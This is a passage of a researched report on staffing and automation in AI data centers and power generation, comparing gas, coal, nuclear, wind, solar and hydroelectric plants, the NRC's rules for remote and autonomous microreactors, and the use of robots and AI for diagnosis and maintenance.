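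For now the evidence favors machines simpler than humanoids. The robots in regular use do narrow jobs, and most work with standard objects in predictable places. New AI campuses seem likely to follow this pattern and install racks that robots can service easily, because their owners are buying new hardware anyway. Humanoids have a better chance in older buildings, where replacing every rack would cost more than buying robots.

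The supply of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Annual sales of new industrial robots are about 500,000, roughly the same as in 2021, according to a Deloitte report cited by Fortune. Turyshev estimated that a gigawatt of orbital computing would need 250 to 350 robots. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would need at most 35,000, or 7 percent of one year's sales. Most of today's industrial robots could not do the work, but factories already make robots in large enough numbers.

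### Work that robots still leave to people

In January 2026, Data Center Frontier listed cabling, swapping server components and cleaning around liquid-cooled equipment among the jobs that remained difficult. It expected basic hands-on work to move from remote control toward partial autonomy in 24 to 48 months, or between early 2028 and early 2030. The article gives no method for this estimate, and its author wrote it partly with an AI tool, so it is better evidence of what the industry expects than of what will happen.

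No robot in regular use appears to repair leaks in liquid-cooling systems. Patrol robots can look for leaks, and automatic valves can shut off the flow, but a person then has to drain the pipe, replace the faulty part, refill the system and remove trapped air. A wet floor also makes it harder for a robot to move. SoftBank's automatic connectors would let a robot remove a whole server that had a leak inside it, but would not help with a leak in the pipes that feed the rack.

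People also still do the high-voltage work. Meta's tests include cutting power to individual pieces of equipment, which is very different from replacing a circuit breaker or repairing a transformer. For those jobs, electricians have to isolate the equipment, prove that it is dead, connect it to earth and handle parts that can weigh hundreds of kilograms. A mistake can kill someone or shut down a whole building. Robots don't overhaul generators, chillers or large pumps either. These jobs are less frequent and more varied than cable faults, so companies have less to gain from building a robot for each one.

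Robots need maintenance, and none of those in use seems to repair other robots. Hong and colleagues prefer small robots with shared parts, partly to avoid turning data-center technicians into robot technicians. Modular parts make a robot easier for a person to repair and might eventually let another robot do it. Until then, if a site had 50 robots and each broke down twice a year, someone would have to fix one about twice a week.

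## Crews at gas, coal and nuclear plants

A 1,000 MW AI campus would probably have several hundred workers. A gas plant big enough to supply it might have about 30, while a nuclear plant might have more than 900. Most of the difference comes from fuel handling, security and regulation. Gas, coal and nuclear plants already make most of their minute-to-minute adjustments automatically.

### Permanent staff

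The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants. They burn gas in a turbine similar to a jet engine, then use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine.

| Plant | Capacity | Permanent staff | Staff per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 1,000 MW | 25 to 40 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Coal | 1,000 MW | 150 to 300 | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| Nuclear, one reactor | 1,000 MW | 940 | 0.94 |
| Nuclear, two reactors | 2,000 MW | 1,160 | 0.58 |

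The nuclear rows are based on World Nuclear News' US averages, applied to 1,000 MW reactors. The gas and coal rows are rough estimates for large modern plants, and older plants with several small units can have many more people per megawatt.

A gas plant needs few people because its fuel arrives by pipe and leaves no ash. Keeping three people on shift at all hours takes about 15 full-time workers. Another ten or so might work days as managers, mechanics and technicians. The turbine's manufacturer often does the major overhauls under contract, so the workers who do them aren't counted in the plant's headcount.

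Coal plants take much more work to run than gas plants. A 1,000 MW plant at full output burns roughly 10,000 tonnes of coal a day, about one trainload. Workers unload the trains, move coal around the pile with bulldozers, and maintain the conveyors and the mills that grind it to powder. Others remove ash and maintain the equipment that cleans the exhaust. Ash and heat also wear down the boiler's tubes until they leak.

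Nuclear plants handle very little fuel by comparison. Most of their extra staff, including armed guards, radiation-protection staff, engineers, trainers and people who check others' work, are there because an accident could be serious. Federal rules reproduced by FindLaw require formal training programs for non-licensed operators, shift supervisors, instrument technicians, and electrical and mechanical maintenance workers, among others.

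### Temporary crews for outages

Permanent headcounts leave out the workers who come for planned shutdowns, called outages. A typical US reactor shuts down for about a month every 18 to 24 months. Around 1,000 temporary workers help replace about a third of the fuel, inspect the reactor and overhaul equipment that nobody can reach while the reactor is running. Averaged over 18 months, their work is equivalent to that of about 56 permanent workers, or perhaps closer to 100 because outage crews often work 72-hour weeks.

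Coal plants usually shut down each unit for a few weeks every year or two, mainly to repair the boiler, and can bring in several hundred contractors for a big outage. Combined-cycle plants schedule their largest maintenance jobs by operating hours. A plant that runs almost constantly might need a major inspection of its hottest turbine parts every three or four years and a full overhaul every six to eight. These jobs can last several weeks and require a few dozen to a few hundred people.

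### In the control room

Control-room operators start their shift with the same kind of handover as at a data center. They then watch trends, respond to alarms and adjust output when the grid operator asks. They also control access to equipment. Before a mechanic opens a pump, for example, an operator isolates it and hangs tags on its switches and valves so that nobody turns it back on. Other operators walk through the plant checking for leaks, low oil levels and unusual noises.

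Most US reactors are pressurized water reactors, which have boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. Their operators also have to dilute the boron as the fuel burns up, often a little each day. Otherwise, the reactor would gradually run cooler and eventually lose power.

Starting a plant takes more human work than running it, though software handles much of the startup at a gas plant. After an operator gives the start command, a motor spins the turbine, air clears out any leftover gas, the burners light, and the generator synchronizes with the grid. The steam equipment has to warm up slowly because thick metal can crack if it heats unevenly. A combined-cycle plant that stopped overnight may return to full output in about an hour, but one that has gone cold can take several hours.

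A cold coal plant can take 12 hours or more to start. Its crew warms the boiler with oil or gas burners, then brings in the coal mills one at a time. A reactor takes days to restart after refueling. Operators heat the cooling system, test the safety equipment and slowly withdraw the control rods until the chain reaction sustains itself. They then hold the reactor at several power levels for more tests.

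Emergency shutdowns are automatic at gas, coal and nuclear plants. At a gas plant, valves cut off the fuel almost at once, and backup pumps keep oil flowing to the bearings as the shaft slows. A motor then has to turn the shaft for hours so that it doesn't bend as it cools. At a coal plant, controls cut off the fuel, but operators still have to manage the water level and pressure in the hot boiler.

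Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within a few seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor that generates 1,000 MW of electricity makes about 3,000 MW of heat at full power. Immediately after shutdown it still makes around 200 MW, and a day later about 15 MW. Backup pumps start automatically to remove this heat. The crew follows a written procedure to confirm that the rods are in, the safety equipment has power and cooling water is flowing. If a pump has failed to start, an operator tries to start it by hand.

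People become more important as the hours pass, because tanks run low and someone usually has to switch to another water supply. Newer designs allow more time. The Westinghouse AP1000, a large reactor, can cool its core for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

### Gas turbines with nobody on site

Some gas plants already run with no one on site. Most of these are peaking plants, which run only when demand is high and have gas turbines but no steam equipment. An operator in a distant control room sends the start command, and software at the plant does the rest. If the turbine fails to start, a technician drives to the plant.

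Removing the crew from a combined-cycle plant is harder. The steam side adds pumps, valves and a water-treatment system, and impurities in the water can damage the boiler and turbine. Most combined-cycle plants also run far more hours than peaking plants, so they have less idle time for repairs. A company that wanted to power a data center with nobody on site could use gas turbines alone, without the steam side, but they would burn roughly 50% more gas for the same electricity.

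### How long plants can run

The table gives typical times before each type of plant needs fuel, other supplies or planned maintenance. They assume that nothing important breaks first.

| Plant | Fuel | Other supplies | Planned maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | Minutes to hours if the pipeline fails, or a few days with backup oil | Weeks for ammonia and water-treatment chemicals | Major turbine inspection every 3 to 4 years |
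| Coal | One to three months in the pile, but often less than a day in the bunkers that feed the boiler | Days to weeks for limestone, ammonia and ash removal | Boiler outage every 1 to 2 years |
| Nuclear | 18 to 24 months | About a week of diesel for backup generators | During refueling |

A coal plant with three months of coal in its pile could therefore stop within a day if nobody moved the coal. An unattended gas plant would probably run longer, provided the pipeline kept its pressure, which depends on compressors and crews elsewhere.

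A reactor has by far the longest fuel supply, but its many safety systems can shut it down over a minor fault, and restarting it takes a crew. A few types can refuel without stopping. One of these, Unit 1 at Darlington in Canada, ran for 1,106 days in a row, about three years, until early 2021. It had a full staff throughout, so its run doesn't show that large reactors and turbines could operate that long without daily care.

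### Inspection robots

Robots at power plants mostly replace scaffolding and trips into dangerous places. Crawlers with magnetic wheels climb boiler walls and measure the metal's thickness with ultrasound. Drones look for damage inside boilers and chimneys, so a crew may not have to spend days building scaffolding first. Thin crawlers can inspect the gap inside a large generator, which can spare a crew from pulling out a rotor that weighs many tonnes.

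Nuclear plants have used robots for decades because of radiation. In many reactors, steam generators transfer heat through thousands of thin metal tubes. To inspect the tubes, workers used to climb into the chamber below them, where some could stay only a few minutes before reaching their radiation limit. Remote machines now do most of this inspection and can also plug damaged tubes. Technicians still install and supervise the machines and analyze the results, so the robots have reduced radiation exposure and outage time more than they have reduced permanent staffing.

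### The minimum crew at a US reactor

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require anyone who works a US reactor's controls to have a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An operator can work the controls, while a senior operator can also direct other operators. In 1983 the NRC set a minimum number of each that every plant must have on shift at all times. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes this rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), as a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

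| Reactors on site | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, shut down | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One, running | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two running, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two running, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |

While a reactor is running, a senior operator must always be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. Plants also need people without these licenses on shift. The NRC published a crew table for one plant that lists six positions, including a shift technical advisor, who provides engineering advice.

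Each post takes about five workers, so the four-person minimum requires 20 licensed operators, or about 2 percent of the staff at a plant with 940 people. Plants employ more licensed operators than that, partly because operators spend so much time in training. Even if the NRC abolished the minimum, a large plant would still need most of its workforce. Plants can already ask for an exemption, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*.

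### What Part 53 changes

The NRC's newer licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. Companies can use it instead of the older rules. It does not set a fixed number of operators. Instead, each company proposes a staffing plan, and the NRC decides whether it is good enough.

The requirements depend on whether the plant needs people to deal with an accident. If it does, federal regulations (eCFR) require the company to use studies of how people would do the work to show that its operators can keep the plant safe in every mode of operation. The NRC also expects the plan to explain how the crew would get engineering help with problems its training didn't cover.

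If a reactor's design can handle accidents without human action, the company can use "generally licensed reactor operators". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they replace the individually licensed operators that the older rules require. The plant still needs licensed people, but the NRC doesn't have to issue a license to each one.

Part 53 also lets a reactor change its output automatically to follow demand. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, either an automatic system or a licensed operator must be able to block a change that could make the plant unsafe, so a person doesn't have to approve each one. But only licensed people may work the controls, and one must be present when workers load or move fuel in a reactor that is shut down.

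The rules for large reactors may change further. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### The case for remote microreactors

Staffing rules matter much more for microreactors, which generate about 20 MW or less. A 1,000 MW campus would need 50 reactors of 20 MW. If each reactor needed four licensed people on shift at all times, the campus would need about 1,000 operators to cover every shift. If one person could watch ten reactors, it would need about 25. Neither figure includes guards or maintenance workers.

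Developers have told the NRC they are interested in running microreactors remotely or autonomously. Purdue University, which has its own research reactor, expects a single control center to run many small reactors for efficiency. It also argues that digital controls would let AI tools detect problems between maintenance visits, which could make reactors safer and help them last longer.

The safety argument for small reactors is that they contain less fuel and produce less heat after shutdown. According to POWER, a trade magazine, many designs would cool themselves by gravity and the natural circulation of air or liquid, with little or no help from an operator. Developers also hope to run some designs for years without refueling.

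Little operating experience supports any of this. SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*, a summary of a mid-2026 news article, reports that no commercial microreactor was running anywhere in the world at the time.

The closest test so far used PUR-1, Purdue's low-power reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced that computers in Idaho had automatically adjusted the reactor's power through a cloud system in Virginia. The computers moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The team then added a reinforcement-learning model to make the system more autonomous. The reactor's own safety systems could override the automatic control throughout.

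The test showed that remote software can hold a small reactor steady. To run a commercial reactor, software would also have to start it up, handle equipment failures and keep it running for months, and the announcement doesn't report tests of any of these.

### The NRC's proposed rules

In May 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors and other low-risk designs. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) concludes that the fixed operator numbers are unsuitable for most of these reactors. As in Part 53, each company would propose its own staffing plan. To qualify, it would have to show that an accident would expose a person outside the site's restricted area to no more than 1 rem of radiation. US rules allow a nuclear worker 5 rem each year.

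Part 57 would allow both remote and autonomous operation, which the NRC calls a "paradigm shift" for the industry and itself. But the agency also asked the public whether it should allow such operation at all and what extra requirements it might need.

POWER reports that under the NRC's proposed Part 57 rules, one licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, also describes a plan to use targeted inspections instead of full-time inspectors at each site.

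An autonomous reactor would still involve people. The NRC would require controls that let a licensed operator shut the reactor down immediately. If an unstaffed site used more highly enriched fuel than today's large reactors do, its owner would have to check the fuel inventory at least every six months instead of every 12. That would probably mean at least two visits a year, plus any for repairs.

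The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposal in June. Their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) argues that many of the designs are largely untested and that the NRC would let companies choose too many of their own standards. They want explicit technical requirements for each type of reactor and fuel. This is a reasonable worry for a reactor with no crew, because an error in the safety analysis could leave it depending on people who aren't there. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group, is more sympathetic to lighter rules for low-risk reactors in its analysis *Part 57*, but it too treats the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation as a test of whether the rule will work.

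A presidential order set a November 23, 2026 deadline for the final rule. The NRC had apparently not finished it by October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under that order.

Several developers already plan to apply for licenses, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*. The NRC expects to issue an operating license six to 12 months after it accepts an application, if construction is finished on time. The rule would take effect 30 days after publication. Even if the NRC met its deadline and accepted an application immediately, the first license under Part 57 would not come before mid-2027.

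Large numbers of reactors would take much longer. The NRC's cost analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each built one 20 MW reactor, they would add about 45 GW, enough for about 45 campuses of 1,000 MW.

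## Remote operation of wind, solar and hydroelectric fleets

Companies have run wind, solar and hydroelectric plants remotely for years, but they are still seeking permission to run nuclear reactors that way. Most wind and solar farms have no operator on site, and the staff of one control room may oversee hundreds of them. Repairs are much less automated, and crews still drive out to do most of them.

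### From alarm to repair crew

A wind turbine's own controller turns it to face the wind, sets the angle of the blades and connects the generator once the wind is strong enough. If a part gets too hot or vibrates too much, the controller stops the turbine. Solar farms have inverters, which turn direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid, and hydroelectric stations have governors, which control the flow of water. All of this equipment can run without outside instructions, so losing the data connection doesn't normally stop it.

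Companies supervise it through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), the systems that let operators watch and command equipment from afar. The data goes to a remote operations center, a staffed room that monitors and controls many distant sites. Iberdrola's *Renewable Energy Operation Center (CORE) of USA* describes how this works at the Spanish power company's center in Portland, Oregon:

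1. A control system at each wind or solar farm records how the machines and the substation are performing and sends the data to Portland.
2. Software there simplifies the data so that operators can quickly spot a breakdown.
3. An operator investigates the cause and decides what to do.
4. The operator fixes the problem remotely if possible, or calls a maintenance crew near the site.

Many remote fixes are simple. Modern Power Systems' *How big data can lead to lower wind power costs* gives the example of a turbine that stops because a temperature is outside its allowed range and can then return to operation. But low gearbox oil requires someone to go and look for the leak. ACCIONA's *CECOER, full control over renewable energies* describes an oil alarm from a turbine in Waubra, Australia, that triggers a response at the company's center in northern Spain, more than 10,000 kilometers away.

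Operators also cut a plant's output when the grid operator needs less power. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has its own center for supervising renewables. The center supervised 450 plants in its early years and now supervises more than 4,500, according to *Since its launch, the Renewable Energy Control Centre has integrated electricity equivalent* (2026).

### How many people work in the control rooms

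Iberdrola's oldest center, in Toledo, Spain, opened in 2003 with 29 wind farms. A team of about 50 there now controls more than 13 GW (Iberdrola España, 2025). The sites are in eleven countries and include solar farms, substations and batteries (Iberdrola España, *Toledo Renewables Operation Centre*). ACCIONA Energía has 100 people for about 12 GW.

*What It Takes To Operate 5,500 Megawatts of Renewable Energy* (Williamson, 2025) describes a Duke Energy center in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a team of about 20. When Iberdrola opened its Portland center in 2010, it planned to employ 25 people there, according to Evwind's *Iberdrola Renewables opens in Portland the most advanced wind energy control facility*.

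| Center | Fleet | Staff | Staff per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberdrola, Toledo | Over 13 GW at more than 300 sites | About 50 | 0.004 |
| ACCIONA, Sarriguren, Spain | About 12 GW at more than 400 plants | 100 | 0.008 |
| Duke Energy, Charlotte | 5.5 GW: 76 hydroelectric units, 33 solar sites and a few batteries | About 20 | 0.004 |
| Iberdrola, Portland, at opening | 3.9 GW at 41 wind farms | 25 planned | 0.006 |

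These headcounts include engineers, analysts and IT staff as well as operators. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, Duke could have at most about four people on duty at all hours, and Toledo about ten. Toledo's ratio may also be too low, because Iberdrola's centers share data and some of the 13 GW may have a second control room elsewhere.

Small fleets need far more control-room staff per megawatt. Duke opened a separate center for wind and solar in 2009. It had a manager and one operator per shift for 300 MW, according to Duke Energy's *High-tech control center helps grow renewable energy*. Covering every shift would take about six people, including the manager, or 0.02 per megawatt, which is five times the ratio at Duke's Charlotte center for hydroelectric and solar plants.

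A company can add a lot of capacity before it needs another operator. *Behind the scenes at our Denver Operational Control Center* (2026), by the renewable energy company RES, reports that the center started with about 250 MW at ten sites and had reached 3.4 GW at 24 sites by March 2026. Duke expects its Charlotte center to nearly triple its capacity to more than 16 GW by 2030. Williamson reports that the team will grow too, but gives no target.

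### Faults at wind farms

Operators fix most detected problems without sending anyone to the site. ACCIONA Energía records more than 500,000 incidents a year across its fleet and resolves 60 percent of them remotely. The turbine manufacturer Siemens Gamesa reports a higher share, more than 85 percent, in *Remote Services for wind farms*.

The two companies are probably counting different things. ACCIONA's incidents also come from hydroelectric plants, solar farms and 300 substations, while Siemens Gamesa is advertising a service for turbines. Siemens Gamesa's share may have changed little over the years, since Modern Power Systems reported about 85 percent for Siemens' turbines roughly a decade ago. One possible reason is that remote operators can restart a machine but can't replace a part.

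Neither percentage measures how often a crew visits a turbine. ACCIONA's remaining 40 percent comes to about 200,000 incidents a year, or 17 per megawatt. At that rate, a 4 MW turbine would have 67 a year, more than one a week, which is too many for each to need a separate trip. Some are probably repeated alarms from one fault, and a crew can fix several problems in one visit.

Published failure rates for wind turbines range from less than one to about ten a year, depending on the turbine and on what counts as a failure. Sensors, electrical parts and controls fail often but usually take only a few hours to fix. Gearboxes, generators and blades fail less often, but replacing one can require a large crane and weeks of waiting. Turbines restart on their own after many stops, such as those caused by storms. Companies rarely publish a count of these restarts.

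A reasonable estimate is that crews visit a modern turbine on land once a year for planned service and about six times for faults. Reaching an offshore turbine takes a boat or helicopter and calm weather, so crews visit less readily and try to combine jobs.

One technician can look after roughly six to twelve turbines on land. The US has about 13,000 wind technicians and 75,000 turbines, or nearly six turbines per technician, but some technicians work on construction or travel between sites to do specialized repairs.

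With this level of maintenance, most turbines are available nearly all the time. Iberdrola aims to keep its 39 British wind farms operational more than 97 percent of the time, according to its *Renewable energy operation centre (CORE) in the United Kingdom*. A turbine that just met that target would be down for about 11 days a year.

### Staffing a 1 GW wind fleet

The table gives the estimated number of full-time equivalent (FTE) staff that a hypothetical company would need for 250 onshore wind turbines of 4 MW each, spread over several sites. One FTE is 1,750 working hours a year. The hours per turbine are assumptions and would vary with the age of the fleet and the distance between sites.

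| Work | Assumption | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | Share of a large center, at 0.004 to 0.008 staff per MW | 4 to 8 |
| Planned service | 50 hours per turbine | 7 |
| Fault visits | 6 visits per turbine, with two technicians for five hours each | 9 |
| Blade work and larger repairs | 20 hours per turbine | 3 |
| Lost time | Bad weather, and waiting for parts or access | 6 |
| Site managers, planners, storekeepers and substation electricians | Shared between sites | 8 |
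| Total | | 37 to 41 |

The 25 technicians work out to one for every ten turbines. The control room accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of the staff, so the company would still need 33 people if software replaced every operator. If the company ran its own control room with two operators on duty at all times, it would need about ten people there instead of four to eight.

The fleet would have about 0.04 staff per megawatt, similar to a combined-cycle gas plant. But onshore wind turbines average about 35 percent of their full output, so matching the annual energy use of a 1,000 MW AI campus would take about 2,900 MW of them. Running them would take about 110 people, compared with about 30 for gas and more than 900 for a single large reactor. The campus would also need batteries or other power plants for calm weather.

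### The Enercon outage of 2022

On February 24, 2022, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut the remote link to wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, which was not the direct target. The outage affected 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 GW, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022).

The turbines kept producing electricity. Enercon said they would run in automatic mode and could regulate themselves, Evwind reported. Grid operators could still reduce their output. But Enercon's service staff could no longer see alarms from the affected turbines, so the company asked the turbines' owners and operators to report faults.

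Restoring the link took weeks because crews had to go to the wind farms. By March 22, after 26 days, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms, while 618 remained cut off. By April 19, after 54 days, more than 95 percent of the turbines were back online, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Enercon replaced satellite equipment at some sites and moved others to mobile networks. Many farms had no backup link, so Enercon began preparing one for owners to buy.

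The outage is good evidence that a large fleet can run for weeks without its usual remote supervision. It is much weaker evidence that the fleet could run without people, because crews could still visit stopped turbines. Enercon doesn't appear to have published how many turbines stopped or how much electricity its customers lost.

Wind fleets need repair crews to keep running. If each turbine had six faults a year that stopped it until someone came to fix it, and the faults happened at random, about 61 percent of turbines would still be running after a month without people, about 22 percent after three months, and almost none after a year. The decline could be slower, since not every fault stops a turbine, or faster, since this rough calculation leaves out faults that operators normally clear from the control room. Either way, an unmaintained wind fleet would probably lose capacity much faster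 than the AI chips it powered, which fail at roughly 5 percent a year.

### Solar farms and batteries

Solar farms need less repair because panels have few moving parts. Inverters automatically start at dawn, shut down at dusk and usually reconnect a few minutes after a grid disturbance. If a fault stops an inverter, an operator can often restart it remotely, but a technician has to replace a broken fan, fuse or circuit board. A failed central inverter can take several megawatts offline. Many farms instead use hundreds of small inverters, so each failure takes less capacity offline, but crews have more inverters to replace.

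A 100 MW solar farm might need the equivalent of two to five full-time technicians, or 0.02 to 0.05 per megawatt. Technicians often cover several sites. Contractors do much of the remaining work, including mowing and cleaning.

How much cleaning solar panels need depends on the climate. Rain keeps panels fairly clean in wet regions, but desert dust can cut output by a tenth or more within weeks. Plants are more of a problem in wet regions, where they grow best and can shade the lowest panels within a season or two. Dry grass is also a fire risk. Workers mow between the rows, and some solar farms bring in sheep to graze.

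Cleaning solar panels is easy to automate because they stand in long, straight rows. In deserts, robots travel along the rows at night and brush off the dust without water. Technicians still replace the robots' brushes and batteries and free robots that get stuck. Mowing is harder to automate because the mowers have to cross rough ground and avoid posts and cables. Companies also use robots to lift and place panels, which saves labor during construction but doesn't reduce the staff needed to run the farm.

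Grid batteries usually have no staff on site either. Each battery container has a control system that balances the charge between cells, runs the cooling and disconnects the battery if it gets too hot. Operators or trading software control charging and discharging remotely. People replace failed modules, pumps and inverters, and deal with fires. Most grid batteries can supply full power for only two to four hours, so they can cover an evening peak or a short fault but not a week with little wind.

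### Why hydroelectric stations can run alone

Engineers automated hydroelectric stations more than a century ago. *The automatic hydroelectric plant* (Drabelle and Bonnett, 1918) describes a station in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with three 400-kilowatt generators and no operator. A float switch started a generator when the water reached a set height, or someone could start it by pressing a button in a steam plant elsewhere. Relays and motors then partly opened the water gates, brought the machine close to normal speed and connected it to the grid. After that, they powered the generator's magnets, weakly at first and then fully, and opened the gates the rest of the way. The generator reached full load in about 40 seconds.

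Hydroelectric generation is well suited to automation. A station has no fuel to unload, no boiler to warm up and no ash to remove. Its turbine turns fairly slowly, and valves or vanes can shut off the water if something goes wrong. At stations that use water as the river supplies it, the controls can adjust to the flow automatically. *Hydropower generation* (Lavy, 2004) describes other stations in France that follow a set program or take commands from a distant center.

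Even so, many companies kept operators at their stations for decades. Duke staffed each of its stations around the clock and coordinated them by phone until it moved control to one office in 2000. In Ontario, a company now runs eight plants with 48 generating units from one room and no longer needs local operators, according to Hydropower & Dams' *Low cost operations centre for eight small hydro plants in Canada*. It recovered the cost in less than five years.

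Kansai Electric in Japan has combined several regional systems that control about 150 plants. *Next Generation Hydroelectric Control System* (Ishisaka, 2025) describes a setup with one operating site, a backup operating site and two separate server sites. The software starts and stops generators according to the next day's schedule and can also start one if the water level stays too high for a set time. If a generator trips, the software reduces output at upstream stations, a job operators used to do by hand, so that water doesn't build up behind the stopped generator.

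Very small stations can run with simpler equipment. Frid (2024), in *Smartplant Hydro*, describes a 1 MW plant that Statkraft, a Norwegian power company, controls through an app. Users can start or stop it, change its settings and look through its cameras, and it alerts them to problems by text message or phone call. The plant keeps running if the connection fails.

### China's "few on duty" stations

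Chinese operators often describe their remotely controlled stations with a phrase meaning roughly "no one on watch, few on duty". Nobody sits in the control room, but a small crew stays at or near the station to maintain the equipment and handle emergencies.

*基于远方集中控制的小水电企业生产管理模式优化的探索实践* (Luo and Yang, 2016) describes a company in Sichuan with two mountain hydroelectric stations totaling 23 MW. The company had 54 employees before the 2008 earthquake, which badly damaged both stations, and many employees later left. Instead of hiring replacements, the company rebuilt the stations for remote control from a nearby city. By 2015, 33 employees were doing the work of the original 54, and the company planned to reduce the staff to 27.

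Even with 27 people, the Sichuan company would have 1.2 per megawatt, about eight times the 0.15 that Luo and Yang give for the most efficient large hydroelectric companies. It has four dams to look after for only 23 MW. Remote control accounts for only part of the reduction in staff, because the company also combined operating and maintenance jobs that separate teams used to do.

China's state-owned power company Datang is converting its small and medium stations to what it calls "closed-door" operation, in which they are unattended and monitored remotely. It had converted 107 of a planned 116 stations by late 2025, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, and expected to finish the rest by the end of 2026.

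### Gates, debris and dam safety

A hydroelectric generator can shut itself down safely, but the river keeps flowing. If the turbines stop during a flood, an operator or an automatic system has to open the dam's gates, because water could otherwise rise over the dam. Opening them without warning could drown people downstream.

Companies can now operate some of these gates remotely. Duan, Chen and Liu (2021), in *Research and practice*, report remote control of flood gates at large stations on China's Dadu River, with an automatic emergency mode. People still make many of the decisions. In late September 2025, for example, Datang's control center forecast that typhoon rain would nearly double the flow into its Longtan reservoir, and told stations along the river to prepare. Longtan opened its gates on October 4, and downstream stations began releasing water a minute later.

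Debris is harder to deal with remotely. Metal racks keep branches and rubbish out of the turbines. If a rack clogs, less water reaches the turbine and the station generates less power. Automatic rakes can clear leaves and small branches from the racks, but after a storm workers may need a crane to remove whole trees.

Dams also need inspections because a new crack or wet patch may appear where there is no instrument to measure water pressure, leakage or movement. *GB/T50964-2014小型水电站运行维护技术规范(英文版)* (2014), a Chinese standard for small stations, requires staff to check dams regularly for cracks, leaks and unusual movement. A missed inspection might not cause problems for years, so a station could keep generating long after staff stopped maintaining its dam properly.

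A study for the US Army Corps of Engineers shows why an owner might keep people at a plant that could run without them. The Corps had five operators at each of six plants on the Missouri River and five more at a shared control center, 35 in all. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* describes a plan to control all six plants remotely, with ten controllers, a supervisor and a support engineer at the center.

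Removing every operator from the plants would have cut operating costs by 36 percent. But maintenance workers would have had to work at least 25 hours of overtime a week to answer call-outs and do other operating work. The study recommended keeping one operator at each of the two simplest plants and two at each of the others, for a total of 22 people, including those in the control center. The plant operators would isolate equipment and inspect the plants, working mainly when maintenance crews were there.

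The plants' operators also helped people whose boats had capsized, sheltered campers in storms and restored power to a fish hatchery that used electric heat. The Corps would have had to find someone else to do this work.

Hydroelectric stations could probably run the longest without people. A well-maintained station with a full reservoir might run for months, but a single trip that needs a manual reset could stop it on the first day. A station would be much less likely to keep running through a flood season with no one to clear debris or free a stuck gate.

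### AI diagnosis, drones and blade robots

Machine learning can give maintenance crews earlier warning of wear. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (Gigoni, Betti and colleagues, 2019) describes a system tested on historical faults from 150 turbines in Italy and Romania. The system detected some problems up to two months before the turbine stopped. In a year of live use, it found several faults early enough for operators to schedule repairs before serious damage occurred.

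Siemens Gamesa advertises better results, saying it predicts more than 98 percent of serious component failures and gives troubleshooting advice that is at least 97 percent accurate. It doesn't say how it defines a serious failure or how many false alarms it gets. People are still heavily involved. According to the company's *Offshore service logistics*, more than 130 experts at its center in Brande, Denmark, monitor over 10,000 turbines, each with about 300 sensors. That is about one expert for every 77 turbines.

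More recent research suggests that poor data is still a problem. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) tries to measure how much energy turbines lose when they underperform. A turbine may produce less than expected because it is faulty, its operator has limited its output, or it is protecting its blades in strong wind. The records often don't show which, so software has to infer the cause. The paper argues that any competent SCADA system should label faults, downtime and deliberate cuts in output.

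The offshore wind industry still plans maintenance mainly around SCADA alarms and routine inspections, according to *SafeLLM* (2024), a paper on using language models safely in this work. Language models could help by reading alarm logs and maintenance records together. Researchers have also trained models on sequences of alarms, treating each alarm like a word in a sentence, to predict the next alarm or the repair it will require.

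Earlier diagnosis reduces downtime more than it reduces labor. With two months' warning of a bearing failure, a company can order the part and book a crane before the turbine stops, but a crew still has to fit the bearing. In the 1 GW example, even if better diagnosis halved the number of fault visits, the company would need only four or five fewer technicians than its current 25.

Drones have reduced inspection work. A drone can photograph all three blades of a turbine in about half an hour, while technicians on ropes may need most of a day. At solar farms, drones with thermal cameras find hot spots that indicate damaged cells or loose connections, so crews don't have to test every row by hand. Software sorts the images and marks possible damage, and a person usually checks the results before ordering a repair.

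Robots can also do some of the repairs. Several companies make robots that hang from ropes or crawl along a blade to clean it, sand down worn patches and apply a new coating. They spare workers from doing these jobs on ropes and can sometimes work in wind that would be unsafe for a person. They are probably about Level 2 on Microsoft Research's scale, because a crew has to bring the robot to the turbine, hoist it into place and supervise the job. Few robots work inside the nacelle, the housing at the top of the tower that holds the gearbox and generator, where technicians do many of the repairs in cramped spaces.

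## Grid control rooms and automatic grid control

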